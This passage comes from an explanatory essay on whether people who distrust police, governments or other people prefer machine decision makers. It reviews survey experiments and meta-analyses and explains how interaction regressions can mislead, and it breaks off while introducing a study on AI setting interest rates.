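# Does distrust of human institutions make people prefer machine decision makers?

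## What would show that distrust of people makes someone prefer a machine?

A city where drivers keep running the red light at an intersection can post a police officer there or install a camera that photographs licence plates so that fines can be mailed. A driver who believes that the local police stop people like her for no good reason might prefer the camera, because she could be fined without an officer judging her or ordering her out of the car. Some campaigners are counting on that preference. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement* (2022) describes new supporters of traffic cameras who see them as a way to reduce racial profiling and violent encounters with the police. The survey experiment in *Humans or Machines* presented much the same dilemma in a mock local news story.

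The hypothesis is that people who distrust the humans who would otherwise judge them (police officers, judges, employers, doctors, civil servants) prefer to be judged by a machine. The machine could be a red-light camera, a formula that scores job applications, or a system built on a large language model. The hypothesis is plausible, but it could be wrong for more than one reason. A red-light camera belongs to the police, and a driver may trust the person at headquarters who chose where to put it no more than she trusts the officer on the corner. Or she may trust neither the camera nor the officer and not care which of them fines her.

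### Preferences, and kinds of trust

Algorithm aversion means preferring or trusting a human over a machine for the same decision, and algorithm appreciation means the reverse. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish a strict sense of aversion, in which people prefer the human even though the machine generally performs better, from softer senses, in which the human performs better or nobody knows which does. Only aversion in the strict sense looks like a mistake.

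Sunstein and Gaffe also note that aversion is more likely when a study describes the human as an expert, and appreciation more likely when the human seems unskilled or randomly chosen. This gives the distrust hypothesis some initial plausibility, since a driver who distrusts the police presumably doesn't think the officer judges traffic well. But distrust can involve more than a low opinion of someone's ability. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, models two separate sources of partiality: a belief that one kind of decision maker is less able, and a dislike of dealing with that kind. Better information about quality should reduce the first but not the second. For example, a driver who learns that officers at this intersection ticket fairly may revise her belief about them but still dislike dealing with them.

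At least two kinds of trust matter here. Institutional trust is confidence in a particular body, such as the police, the courts, a health system or a government. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), which covers mostly wealthy countries, reports that on average 40% of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% have low or no trust. People tend to trust the police and the courts significantly more. Asking people whether they trust "the government" is therefore a poor way to measure their trust in the police.

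Generalised trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another* reports that 34% of Americans held this belief in 2023–24, compared with 46% in the General Social Survey in 1972. Low generalised trust could make the driver more or less favourable to the camera. It should appeal to her if she thinks there is no person behind it, but if she thinks of it as the work of programmers and contractors she has never met, she should distrust it about as much as she distrusts everyone else.

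### Three patterns that distrust could produce

Suppose researchers ask people to rate their trust in an officer and in a camera from 0 to 100, then group them by how much they distrust the police. The machine-human gap is a group's rating of the machine minus its rating of the human, so it is negative when the group trusts the human more. The figures below are invented.

| Pattern | Low distrust: officer | Low distrust: camera | Gap | High distrust: officer | High distrust: camera | Gap |
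|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 70 | 50 | −20 | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| Levelling | 70 | 50 | −20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Spillover | 70 | 50 | −20 | 50 | 30 | −20 |

In every row, the low-distrust group rates the camera below the officer (50 − 70 = −20). Majorities in many surveys also prefer the human. In substitution, the distrustful group rates the camera above the officer (50 − 35 = +15), as the hypothesis predicts. In levelling, distrust lowers the officer's rating only to the camera's level (50 − 50 = 0), so the distrustful group prefers neither. In spillover, distrust of the police extends to the camera because the police run it, so both ratings fall by 20 points and the gap stays the same (30 − 50 = −20).

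The difference between these patterns matters to a city council that is considering replacing an officer with a camera. Under substitution, distrustful residents would welcome the change. Under levelling, they would be indifferent. Under spillover, they would like the camera less than their trusting neighbours do, and less than they like the officer. Yet the phrase "distrust reduces algorithm aversion" could accurately describe both substitution and levelling.

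Real data will be messier than the table. Distrust might take 30 points off the officer and 15 off the camera, leaving the officer at 40 and the camera at 35. That gap of −5 is part spillover and close to levelling. An average gap of zero could also mean either that everyone is indifferent or that half the group strongly prefers the camera and the other half strongly prefers the officer.

### The regression

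The ratings usually come from one of two designs. In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of a case and judge it. The researcher varies one feature at random, such as whether an officer or a camera caught a driver, so any average difference in the ratings must come from that feature or from chance. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options, often shown side by side in a table, and several features of each option vary at random. The researcher can then estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick an option.

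With ratings from a vignette experiment, the standard test is a regression with an interaction term:

rating = a + b1·machine + b2·distrust + b3·(machine × distrust)

Here "machine" is 1 if the person judged the camera and 0 if she judged the officer, and "distrust" is 1 for the high-distrust group and 0 for the low. The constant a is what trusting people give the officer, 70 in the table. The coefficient b1 is the gap among trusting people, −20. The coefficient b2 is what distrust does to the officer's rating, and b3 is how far the gap moves as distrust goes from low to high. For any level of distrust, the gap is

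b1 + b3·distrust

The substitution row has b2 = −35 and b3 = +35. Levelling has b2 = −20 and b3 = +20, and spillover has b2 = −20 and b3 = 0.

A positive b3 shows that the gap moves in the machine's favour as distrust rises, but not that anyone prefers the machine, because b3 is also positive under levelling. Substitution requires b1 + b3·distrust to be above zero for distrustful people. In the levelling row, that sum is −20 + 20 = 0. If b3 were +10 instead, distrustful people would still favour the officer by 10 points.

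If distrust is measured from 0 to 10, the gap changes sign at −b1/b3. With b1 = −20 and b3 = 4 per point, that happens at 5, and the next question is how many people score above 5. With b3 = 1.5, it would happen at about 13, which is off the scale, so even the most distrustful people would favour the officer on average.

Much depends on b1, then, and b1 depends on what participants know. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) argue that some earlier studies favored the human by giving little or unequal information about the algorithm. When they described a human and an algorithmic adviser in equal detail, they found little sign of a default aversion to the algorithm. If b1 is near zero, a small b3 is enough to make distrustful people prefer the machine, though perhaps only by a point or two.

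The sum also has its own standard error (roughly, how far an estimate tends to stray by chance), which is the square root of var(b1) + distrust²·var(b3) + 2·distrust·cov(b1, b3). The standard errors of b1 and b3 aren't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on their covariance. *How much should we trust estimates from multiplicative interaction models* repeats a checklist by Brambor, Clark and Golder, who advise researchers to compute the effect and its confidence interval at meaningful levels of the other variable, and warn them against reading b1 as the machine's overall effect.

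This matters most for levelling, which is a claim that two ratings are about equal. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, found no clear preference among racially minoritised respondents between AI and officials from outside their own group. That result could reflect levelling, or the study could have had too few people to detect a preference. Only a narrow interval around a difference of zero can distinguish the two.

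Researchers often check only one side of an interaction. Berry, Golder and Milton (2012), in *Improving Tests of Theories Positing Interaction*, point out that interactions are symmetric, so if distrust changes the effect of the machine, the machine also changes the effect of distrust. Among 44 papers that plotted such effects, 39 plotted only one side. For the driver, the neglected side is the effect of distrust on each rating, which is b2 for the officer and b2 + b3 for the camera. Suppose b1 is −20 and b3 is +35. If b2 is −35, distrust lowers the officer's rating by 35 points and leaves the camera's unchanged, as the hypothesis predicts. If b2 is zero, distrust leaves the officer's rating unchanged and raises the camera's by 35. The gap between the two ratings is the same in both cases, but in the second, distrust of police officers would be an odd explanation for it, because distrustful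 people rate officers as highly as everyone else does and may simply like the technology.

### How a positive result can mislead

Evidence that the groups differ has to come from the interaction, b3, but researchers sometimes test each group on its own instead. Suppose distrustful drivers rate the camera 25 points above the officer and trusting drivers rate it 10 points above, each with a standard error of 10. Gelman (2005) uses these numbers in *The difference* to show that two groups may not differ reliably even when one result is statistically significant and the other isn't. The difference between the groups is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, and chance alone often produces differences of that size. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) explains that even p-values of 0.2, which looks like no evidence, and 0.005, which looks like strong evidence, can come from two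 identical experiments whose results differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference.

A large, precise estimate of b3 would not by itself show that distrust is the reason, because distrust is not randomly assigned. On average across countries, the OECD finds lower trust among women, younger adults and people with little formal education, and its *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds the strongest links with partisanship and with people's sense of having a political voice. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 21% of Black and 23% of Hispanic Americans express generalised trust, against 40% of White and 38% of Asian Americans, and the differences persist after adjustment for income, education, partisanship and age. If young people are both more distrustful and more at ease with software, b3 will be positive even if distrust has no effect.

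Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, distinguishes the claim that the machine's effect differs between distrustful and trusting people from the claim that it would change if the same people became more distrustful. The first is enough for a council that wants to know who will support the camera, but anyone who says that distrust *makes* people prefer machines has to show the second.

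Adding age or education to the regression as a control, the usual remedy, doesn't remove its effect on the gap between the officer's rating and the camera's, because an age term on its own shifts both ratings by the same amount. Bansak's procedure splits people by what they judged. Among those who judged the camera, the researcher compares distrustful and trusting people who are otherwise alike, does the same among those who judged the officer, and subtracts one result from the other. This works only if the researcher has measured every trait that matters, which is hard to do.

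The alternative is to create the distrust, for example by giving a random half of the participants a news story about police misconduct. The two halves will then be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. But this distrust may be brief. Pew Research Center traces social trust partly to how others have treated a person, and suspicion from a paragraph read two minutes ago may not have the same effect as suspicion from ten years of traffic stops. Lifelong distrust might therefore change the gap even if the story doesn't. If the story does change it, that shows only the effect of a fresh reminder of misconduct.

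The order of the questions can also matter. If participants read about the camera before saying how far they trust the police, what they read may change their answer. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) explains how that can bias the estimated interaction. Asking about the police first avoids this but prompts everyone to think about the police before they judge the camera. The effect of order may be small in practice. The same paper cites Albertson and Jessee, who found that the placement made little difference in a question-wording experiment. Asking about trust in a separate survey some time earlier makes both problems less likely.

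### Ratings, stated choices and real choices

A driver can rate a traffic camera as fairer than a police officer and still pick the officer, because the officer might let her off with a warning. So people who trust a machine more than a person won't necessarily choose the machine. They may also choose differently in real life than on a questionnaire.

The clearest evidence that people's stated preferences can differ from their behaviour comes from research on advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's stated preference for one source didn't predict whether or how they used its advice. In the forecasting experiments of *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people clearly preferred some advisers to others but revised their forecasts in the same way whichever adviser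 they picked. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspect that some findings conflict because one set of studies measured stated preferences and the other measured how far people followed advice. Sunstein and Gaffe point to early evidence that algorithm aversion weakens when decisions have real consequences. These findings apply only loosely to the driver, because she can't ignore a fine as she could ignore advice.

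The few tests so far of how well hypothetical choices match real ones in general disagree. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared survey answers about invented applicants for Swiss citizenship with referendums in which voters had decided on real applicants. Estimates from the best design, a conjoint that showed two applicants side by side, were within about 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers and eight weeks later showed the same employers nearly identical profiles in a survey. The employers' answers did not correspond well with what they had done.

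The survey's resemblance to the real decision can't fully explain this. The Swiss survey closely resembled the real vote because voters had decided from a short leaflet, but Forster and Neugebauer matched their materials carefully too. Only 16% of the employers in their study completed the survey, though those who did looked much like the rest in location and size.

This suggests that a survey would better predict how the driver would vote on a camera than what she would do at the roadside. In most of the cases that matter, such as traffic fines and bail, people don't get to choose who decides, so real choices between a person and a machine are hard to find where distrust is deepest.

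## Whom do most people choose, a person or a machine?

Most people choose a person over a machine when they aren't told how well either one decides. *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (Grzymek and Puntschuh, 2019) reports an online survey, conducted in autumn 2018, of 10,960 people in the 28 countries then in the European Union. In the survey, 64% preferred that humans make decisions about them, and 16% preferred algorithms. More people preferred humans than algorithms in every age group and at every level of education. Even among people who said they knew a lot about algorithms, 60% chose humans.

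The question's wording may have contributed to this result. Participants chose between two statements, each of which combined a preference with a reason. They could favour algorithms as objective and the same for everyone, or accept that algorithms might be objective but express unease about computers making decisions. Neither statement fitted a driver who wanted the camera only because she feared the local police. The question also didn't mention any particular decision, and 48% of participants didn't know what an algorithm was.

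In the same survey, 34% of respondents associated the word "algorithm" with "a lot of power for programmers", the most common choice among ten options. Only 11% picked "fair decisions". Many Europeans apparently associated algorithms with the people who write them, which makes it easier for distrust of people to spread to machines.

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) gave nationally representative samples in six countries ten scenarios, most of which involved a serious risk, and asked whether a human or an algorithm should decide. A strong majority chose the human in every country. A short description of the human's expertise raised the share choosing the human by 3 percentage points, while a short description of the algorithm's data lowered it by 11. Both descriptions together lowered it by 8, the sum of the two separate effects.

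One plausible reason for the imbalance is that people already assume the human is competent but have little idea what the algorithm would base its decisions on. If so, telling them that the doctor is experienced adds almost nothing. Someone who distrusts doctors may not make that assumption, so she might react quite differently to both descriptions.

Two of the same researchers had earlier found no majority. In *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023), Sunstein and Reisch reported that people split about evenly when given no information about the person or the machine, though they called these first findings highly preliminary. Their *In Praise of Computation* (2025) again reported an even split. The later study's representative samples or riskier scenarios might explain the change, but the results don't show which.

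### What people know about cost and accuracy

*Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) is a counterexample to a preference for humans. The survey presented each of about 4,000 Americans with one of four decisions: whether they would win a coffee-shop gift card, get a bank loan, join a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or have to pay a civil traffic fine. Each person was randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision. They were then told how the two compared on cost, speed, accuracy and use of private information, though sometimes the accuracy was left unknown, and were offered the chance to switch. Overall, 52.2% ended up with the algorithm.

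That average depends heavily on the terms the survey offered. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the two researchers' own summary, reports that 61% chose the algorithm when it cost less or paid more, and 43% when the terms were equal. The midpoint of those figures is 52%, so the overall result is about what one would expect if the algorithm offered a better deal to half the participants and the human to none.

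With all other factors equal, 65% of participants chose the human when they didn't know either side's error rate, 60% when both made few errors, and 64% when both made many. So on this question, the study that seems most favorable to algorithms found about as large a majority for humans as the European survey did.

Bambauer and Risch call this initial preference mild, and their participants readily gave it up. When one option made many errors and the other few, 74% picked the more accurate one. Among people first assigned to an error-prone human, 72% switched to an accurate algorithm. The 28% who stayed come closest to algorithm aversion in Sunstein and Gaffe's strict sense, though some may just have kept the option they were given. Access to private information, such as credit reports, made no significant difference.

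Throughout the survey, people tended to keep the decision maker they were first assigned. Of those who started with an algorithm, 62% kept it. Of those who started with a human, 58% kept the human and 42% switched to the algorithm. The random starting point therefore shifted the algorithm's share by 20 points (62 − 42), slightly more than the 18 points from a better price (61 − 43). Once a city has installed a camera, the camera is the default, and that alone may increase support for it.

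This matters for the distrust hypothesis because the same amount of distrust can produce different headline results, depending on the starting point. The table gives real starting points, which can be used to see what would happen if distrust moved a hypothetical 10 people in every 100 from the human to the machine.

| Question | Human | Machine | Human's lead | Lead after the invented shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
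| Grzymek and Puntschuh: decisions about you in general | 64% | 16% | 48 | 28 |
| Bambauer and Risch: all else equal, accuracy unknown | 65% | 35% | 30 | 10 |
| Bambauer and Risch: traffic fine, all offers averaged | 56% | 44% | 12 | −8 |
| Bambauer and Risch: all decisions and offers averaged | 48% | 52% | −4 | −24 |

In the first two rows, distrustful people would still favour the human. In the third, they would favour the machine, which is substitution. In the last row, people favour the machine even before distrust has any effect, so a majority of distrustful people choosing it would be very weak evidence that distrust changed their choice.

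### What kind of decision it is

Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors tried to reconcile the conflicting studies in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies). They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires attention to the individual. Otherwise, people prefer the human. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

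The researchers pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between reactions to the AI and to the human divided by the standard deviation. A positive d favours the AI. When both conditions held, d was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

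Individual studies vary widely around the averages. In a check that left out eight outliers, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67 for the favourable group. Four out of five new studies should fall in that range, so even in this group a new study could easily find mild aversion.

The supplement supports the idea that people prefer humans for personal tasks, but not that they prefer machines for measurable ones. Classing tasks by how capable AI seems predicted a preference for AI, but classing them by how much logical reasoning they involve did not. For highly analytical tasks that needed little personal attention, the average was −0.20, which favored the human. People may accept that a task is a matter of calculation and still doubt that a machine does it better.

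Orbán and Stefkovics's *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found a similar divide in a survey experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary. Participants trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated ones in medical diagnosis, hiring and transport, but not in financial investment. Li, Lai and Wang's *From Tools to Agents* (2025), a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, also found that an AI's capability and role affect whether people accept it.

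The theory suggests two ways in which distrust could matter. People judge a machine's capability against a human's, so a low opinion of the local police makes the camera look better. And a driver who believes that officers single her out might see impersonal treatment as an advantage, though most people see it as a defect. But the meta-analysis can't test either idea. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated how capable AI seems in each context and how much personal attention the task needs. Each context therefore got one score on each dimension, the same for people who trust the human and people who don't. The ratings may also be somewhat circular, since coders may rate AI as capable in just those tasks where they would be happy to use it.

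Some of the variation came from how the studies were designed. AI did better in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. It also did better when separate groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. This may help explain why surveys that force a choice find such large majorities for humans. If everyone rated the officer at 52 and the camera at 50, everyone would pick the officer despite the tiny difference in ratings.

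The preference for AI was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. In the European survey, however, 58% of the most educated people saw more benefits than problems in algorithmic decisions, compared with 35% of the least educated. Both findings can be true, because a pattern among countries need not hold among the people within them. For the same reason, evidence that distrustful countries like machines more would not show that distrustful people do.

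### Who has to live with the result

Much of the evidence for algorithm appreciation comes from studies of advice, which people can ignore, unlike a fine. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The effect was weaker among experienced forecasters and when people could choose their own estimate instead.

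Bambauer and Risch asked about four decisions that affected the participant, and found that people leaned more towards humans as the stakes rose. For the gift card, 56.4% chose the algorithm, but for the traffic fine, 56% chose the human. Stakes can't be the whole explanation, because 58.4% chose the algorithm for the bank loan, which surely matters more than a coffee gift card. The fine was the only decision in which the participant was accused of breaking the law, and people may want a human to hear their side. The survey left out graver decisions such as criminal sentencing, so it can't show whether the preference for humans keeps growing as the stakes rise further.

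People who prefer human decision makers do not always want to exclude machines. The European survey also let participants choose, for ten tasks, between a computer alone, a human alone, and a human who decides after a computer's suggestion. Only 27% wanted humans alone to preselect job candidates, and 19% wanted them alone to assess creditworthiness. Diagnosis was the exception, with 38% wanting a human alone and 31% accepting some role for the computer. Many of the 64% who preferred human decisions in general seem to have objected mainly to a machine making the final decision.

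### Has everyday use of chatbots changed the answer?

The articles in the meta-analysis by Lu and his co-authors date from 2022 or earlier, so they mostly describe people who had never used a modern chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults now use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different.

Experience with algorithms may make people more willing to choose them. Among the personal characteristics that Kaiser and colleagues examined, prior experience with algorithms stood out as a correlate of people's choices. People with good experiences switched from preferring humans to preferring the algorithm once they had read about the algorithm's data. But people who already like algorithms may use them more and enjoy them more, so these findings don't show that experience changes people's preferences.

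Acceptance of automated decisions was rising before chatbots became common. In a repeated German survey by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, acceptance of facial recognition in public spaces rose from 36% in 2018 to 51% in 2022. People were generally more willing to accept automated decisions in areas where they knew the technology was in use. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people in two decades of experiments on consumers' reactions to AI and found mild aversion on average (d = −0.21). The aversion weakened from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, people's opinions of AI were about as favourable as their opinions of humans, but their feelings and behaviour still slightly favoured humans. These experiments concerned consumers, however, and people who are comfortable with an AI shopping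 assistant may still not want a machine to judge them.

The surveys of 2026 suggest that this reluctance persists. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 60% of American adults were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a summer survey of 5,154 adults that casts further doubt on whether people learn about AI by using it. Of those who used AI daily, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of the whole sample. But daily users judged only 49% of 12 statements about AI correctly, compared with 48% for the whole sample. Chatbot use may therefore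 make people more confident without teaching them the kind of facts that changed opinions in the experiments.

Wording still has a large effect. Thompson reported in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (November 2026) that most Americans were comfortable with AI weighing in on their healthcare as long as human oversight remained. A patient could consistently give both this answer and the seemingly opposite one found by Yam and colleagues if what bothers her is a diagnosis that no doctor has checked.

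## Do people who distrust others, or their government, trust machines more?

Most people prefer human decision makers, but a minority who distrust other people or their government may not. Several researchers have tested this, some by asking people whether they trust others in general and some by asking whether they trust the government, and their results conflict. Much seems to depend on whether people imagine the machine as a replacement for the humans they distrust or as a tool those humans use.

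### Distrust of other people

The most direct support for the distrust hypothesis comes from research on content moderation, the screening of social media posts for harmful material. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2024), which first appeared online in 2022, before ChatGPT, reported that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive toward machines. According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, the researchers asked 676 Americans to help test a moderation system that was supposedly still in development. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then saw one of four posts, which the system had either flagged or left alone. Each participant was told that the decision came from an AI, a human, or both working together. A questionnaire afterwards measured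 how much they distrusted other people and trusted AI.

Molina and Sundar explain the result with the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut people use to judge a machine they know little about. Its positive form is the assumption that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and its negative form is the assumption that they can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. Distrustful people leaned toward the positive form, and Sundar adds that they seemed to think of machines as free from ideological bias. If the driver at the red light thinks people in general are careless or spiteful, she has a reason to like a camera, which she believes can't be careless or spiteful.

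In the same experiment, "power users", people with a lot of experience of information technology, trusted AI moderators less because they doubted that machines could detect the nuances of language. So the positive heuristic may partly be a belief about machines that people lose as they gain experience with them. But in the study by Kaiser and colleagues, people with more experience of algorithms were more willing to choose them.

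Distrustful people rated the machine higher than trusting people did, which goes further than levelling, where they only rate the human lower. But they could still trust a human moderator more than an AI one. The order of the questions is also a problem, because watching a human moderator ignore a suicidal post may make someone more likely to say afterwards that she distrusts people.

Conservatives were also more likely to trust AI moderation, and Molina and Sundar suggest this may be because they distrust the mainstream media and social media companies. If so, these participants must have thought of the AI as independent of the company that would run it, since otherwise their distrust of the company should have lowered their trust in its AI.

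*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), a smaller and more recent study, makes the bolder claim that distrust of people leads someone to rely instead on an AI that seems more neutral or competent. It calls this mechanism deferred trust. The participants were 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, 45 of them women, with an average age of 19. For each of 30 situations, they chose one of five guides: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The situations ranged from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge.

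Students chose an adult 35% of the time, AI 28% and a peer 25%, but in a group of nine mostly factual situations they chose AI 74% of the time. For three situations in which AI was the most popular choice, the researchers trained a model to predict which students had chosen it, based on their backgrounds and their prior trust in each guide. They used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones, and then used SHAP to calculate how much each variable contributed to each prediction. In all three situations, lower trust in priests, peers and adults pushed the prediction toward AI.

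The models predicted badly, though. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise their average precision, which was between 0.86 and 0.88 and sounds excellent. But that measure is high whenever the choice is common. Its value under random guessing is simply the share of students who chose AI, and one can work out that share, p, from the other published scores:

accuracy = 1 − p + recall × p × (2 − 1/precision)

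For the first situation, accuracy was 0.61, recall 0.68 and precision 0.81, which implies that about 80% of students chose AI. The other two situations give about the same share. Random guessing would therefore have scored around 0.8 on average precision. Predicting that every student would choose AI would have been right about 80% of the time, while the models were right 61% to 71% of the time. A fairer measure is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random student who chose AI above a random student who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the three models scored 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63. SHAP can show which variables a model used, but that is of little use when the model predicts barely better than guessing.

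Even an accurate model would not have shown that distrust caused the choice, because nobody varied the students' trust. Devout students, for example, might both trust priests more and like chatbots less. The list of guides also produces some of the result, because a student who rules out priests, peers and adults can choose only machines.

People can also turn to a machine for reasons that have little to do with trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was always available and they could ask it things anonymously. One of the Colombian situations was wanting to know whether one is physically attractive. A student might well ask a chatbot because asking her classmates would be embarrassing, even if she trusts them.

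### Distrust of the government

People who distrust their government generally support its use of AI less. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) analysed online surveys from November 2024 of 987 people in the United Kingdom and 2,157 in Japan. Respondents rated their trust in the government from 1 to 7 and their support for AI in public administration from 1 to 5, once for simple routine tasks and once for complex ones. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, ideology and willingness to take risks.

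For simple tasks, each extra point of trust in the government went with 0.134 points more support for AI in the UK and 0.076 in Japan, on a five-point scale. Over the six points from the bottom of the trust scale to the top, that adds up to about 0.8 points in the UK and 0.5 in Japan, which are substantial differences. For complex tasks, the difference between the bottom and the top was 0.5 to 0.6 points in both countries.

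Generalised trust was a weaker predictor, but where it had an effect, it was also evidence against the distrust hypothesis. Britons who trusted other people were somewhat more supportive of AI for simple tasks, whereas Molina and Sundar had found that trusting people were less positive about AI moderation. The different settings might explain this. Replacing a human content moderator with a machine removes an anonymous stranger whom distrustful people would suspect, but an AI in a tax office is still under government control.

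This looks like spillover, but Pickering and colleagues asked only about AI, not about human officials. A Briton who distrusts the government might rate AI a 2 and the civil servants it would replace a 1, in which case distrust would have lowered both ratings but still left AI ahead. Part of the pattern may also reflect a general tendency to view things favourably. In the UK, the coefficient for trust in the government fell by about half, from 0.134 to 0.063, when the researchers controlled for people's fear of AI, their belief in its benefits and their confidence that they knew how it could help them.

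Distrust can apparently make people less receptive even to promises that should attract them. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) draws on surveys of about 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries, one conducted in Canada in 2019 and the other in 15 European countries in March and April 2020. Respondents read that an algorithm might replace a human decision maker, for example in deciding whose taxes to audit or who should get a small-business loan. They then said whether they found each of eight possible reasons for a government to do this acceptable.

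A narrow majority of 55.6% accepted at least five of the eight reasons. Opinion was polarised, since 19% accepted all eight and another 19% accepted none. The most popular reason was reducing fraud against the government, at 64%, and the least popular was making decisions faster, at 47%. Sidhu and colleagues counted "not sure" as a refusal, so some of the people counted as refusing were unsure rather than opposed.

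Populism made no clear difference to support for the eight reasons overall, but people with populist, anti-elite attitudes were less supportive than other people of the three reasons about fairness. One of those three was to make sure that officials' biases don't influence decisions, which might be expected to appeal to someone who believes that a self-serving elite runs the country.

Sidhu and colleagues suggest that populists may care less about whether the government is fair, particularly if fairness means fairness to minorities. But spillover would explain the result just as well, because someone who thinks the elite rigs everything will expect it to rig the algorithm. The survey didn't measure trust in government, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Populism is also an imperfect measure of distrust, because a populist whose own party is in office may trust the government.

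Corruption should be the best case for the hypothesis, because machines don't take bribes. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) cites Castelo's *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion* (2023) for the finding that people in countries with high levels of corruption support AI decisions more than people elsewhere. This favours the hypothesis, but a national average can't show that the citizens who most resent corruption are the ones who support AI. People may also become less averse to algorithms without coming to prefer them to humans.

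National differences may not matter much, at least among richer countries. Sidhu and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only about 2% of the variation in support for algorithmic government. But their sample included only OECD members, so it left out most of the countries where corruption is worst.

### When the other side is in power

People who distrust their government because they strongly dislike the one in power seem to favour machines more than people who distrust all governments. Gur and colleagues surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis between 3 and 5 April 2023, during mass protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. Respondents rated how warmly they felt toward the government and toward AI, from 0 to 100.

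| Group | Government | AI | AI minus government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48.8 | 49.9 | +1 |
| Centre and left | 11.6 | 58.2 | +47 |

People on the right, whose side was in power, felt about equally warm toward the government and AI. Those in the centre and on the left, who mostly opposed the government, felt far warmer toward AI than toward the government. This is the pattern substitution would produce. About four-fifths of the difference between the groups comes from their ratings of the government (37 points) and the rest from their ratings of AI (8 points).

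The centre and left were very cold toward their government and fairly warm toward AI, but on average they were still slightly against giving AI a role in governing. Their support for AI in government decisions averaged 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 is the midpoint, compared with 2.85 on the right.

It is also unclear whether hostility to the government explains the difference. The centre and left were somewhat more open to new technology in general. Within that group, warmth toward the government did not significantly predict support for AI after adjusting for the other measured variables, although an effect would be hard to detect because almost everyone in the group disliked the government. Those who felt less able to influence political decisions did support AI more.

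In the British survey by Pickering and colleagues, conducted a few months after Labour came to power, right-leaning people were more supportive of AI, which counts against left-wing views as the explanation. In both countries, the side out of power liked AI more. This pattern rests on only two countries, and the British data complicate it because trust in the government and right-wing views were each associated with support for AI, even after the researchers adjusted each for the other. Disliking the party in office and distrusting government in general may therefore have opposite effects.

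In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) used an experiment to separate partisanship from personality. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could truthfully tell some people that a president of their own party had appointed Powell and tell others that a president of the opposing party had. In the summer of 2024, they asked about 2,500 Americans whether they would support letting AI set the base interest rate, which is the Federal Reserve's job.

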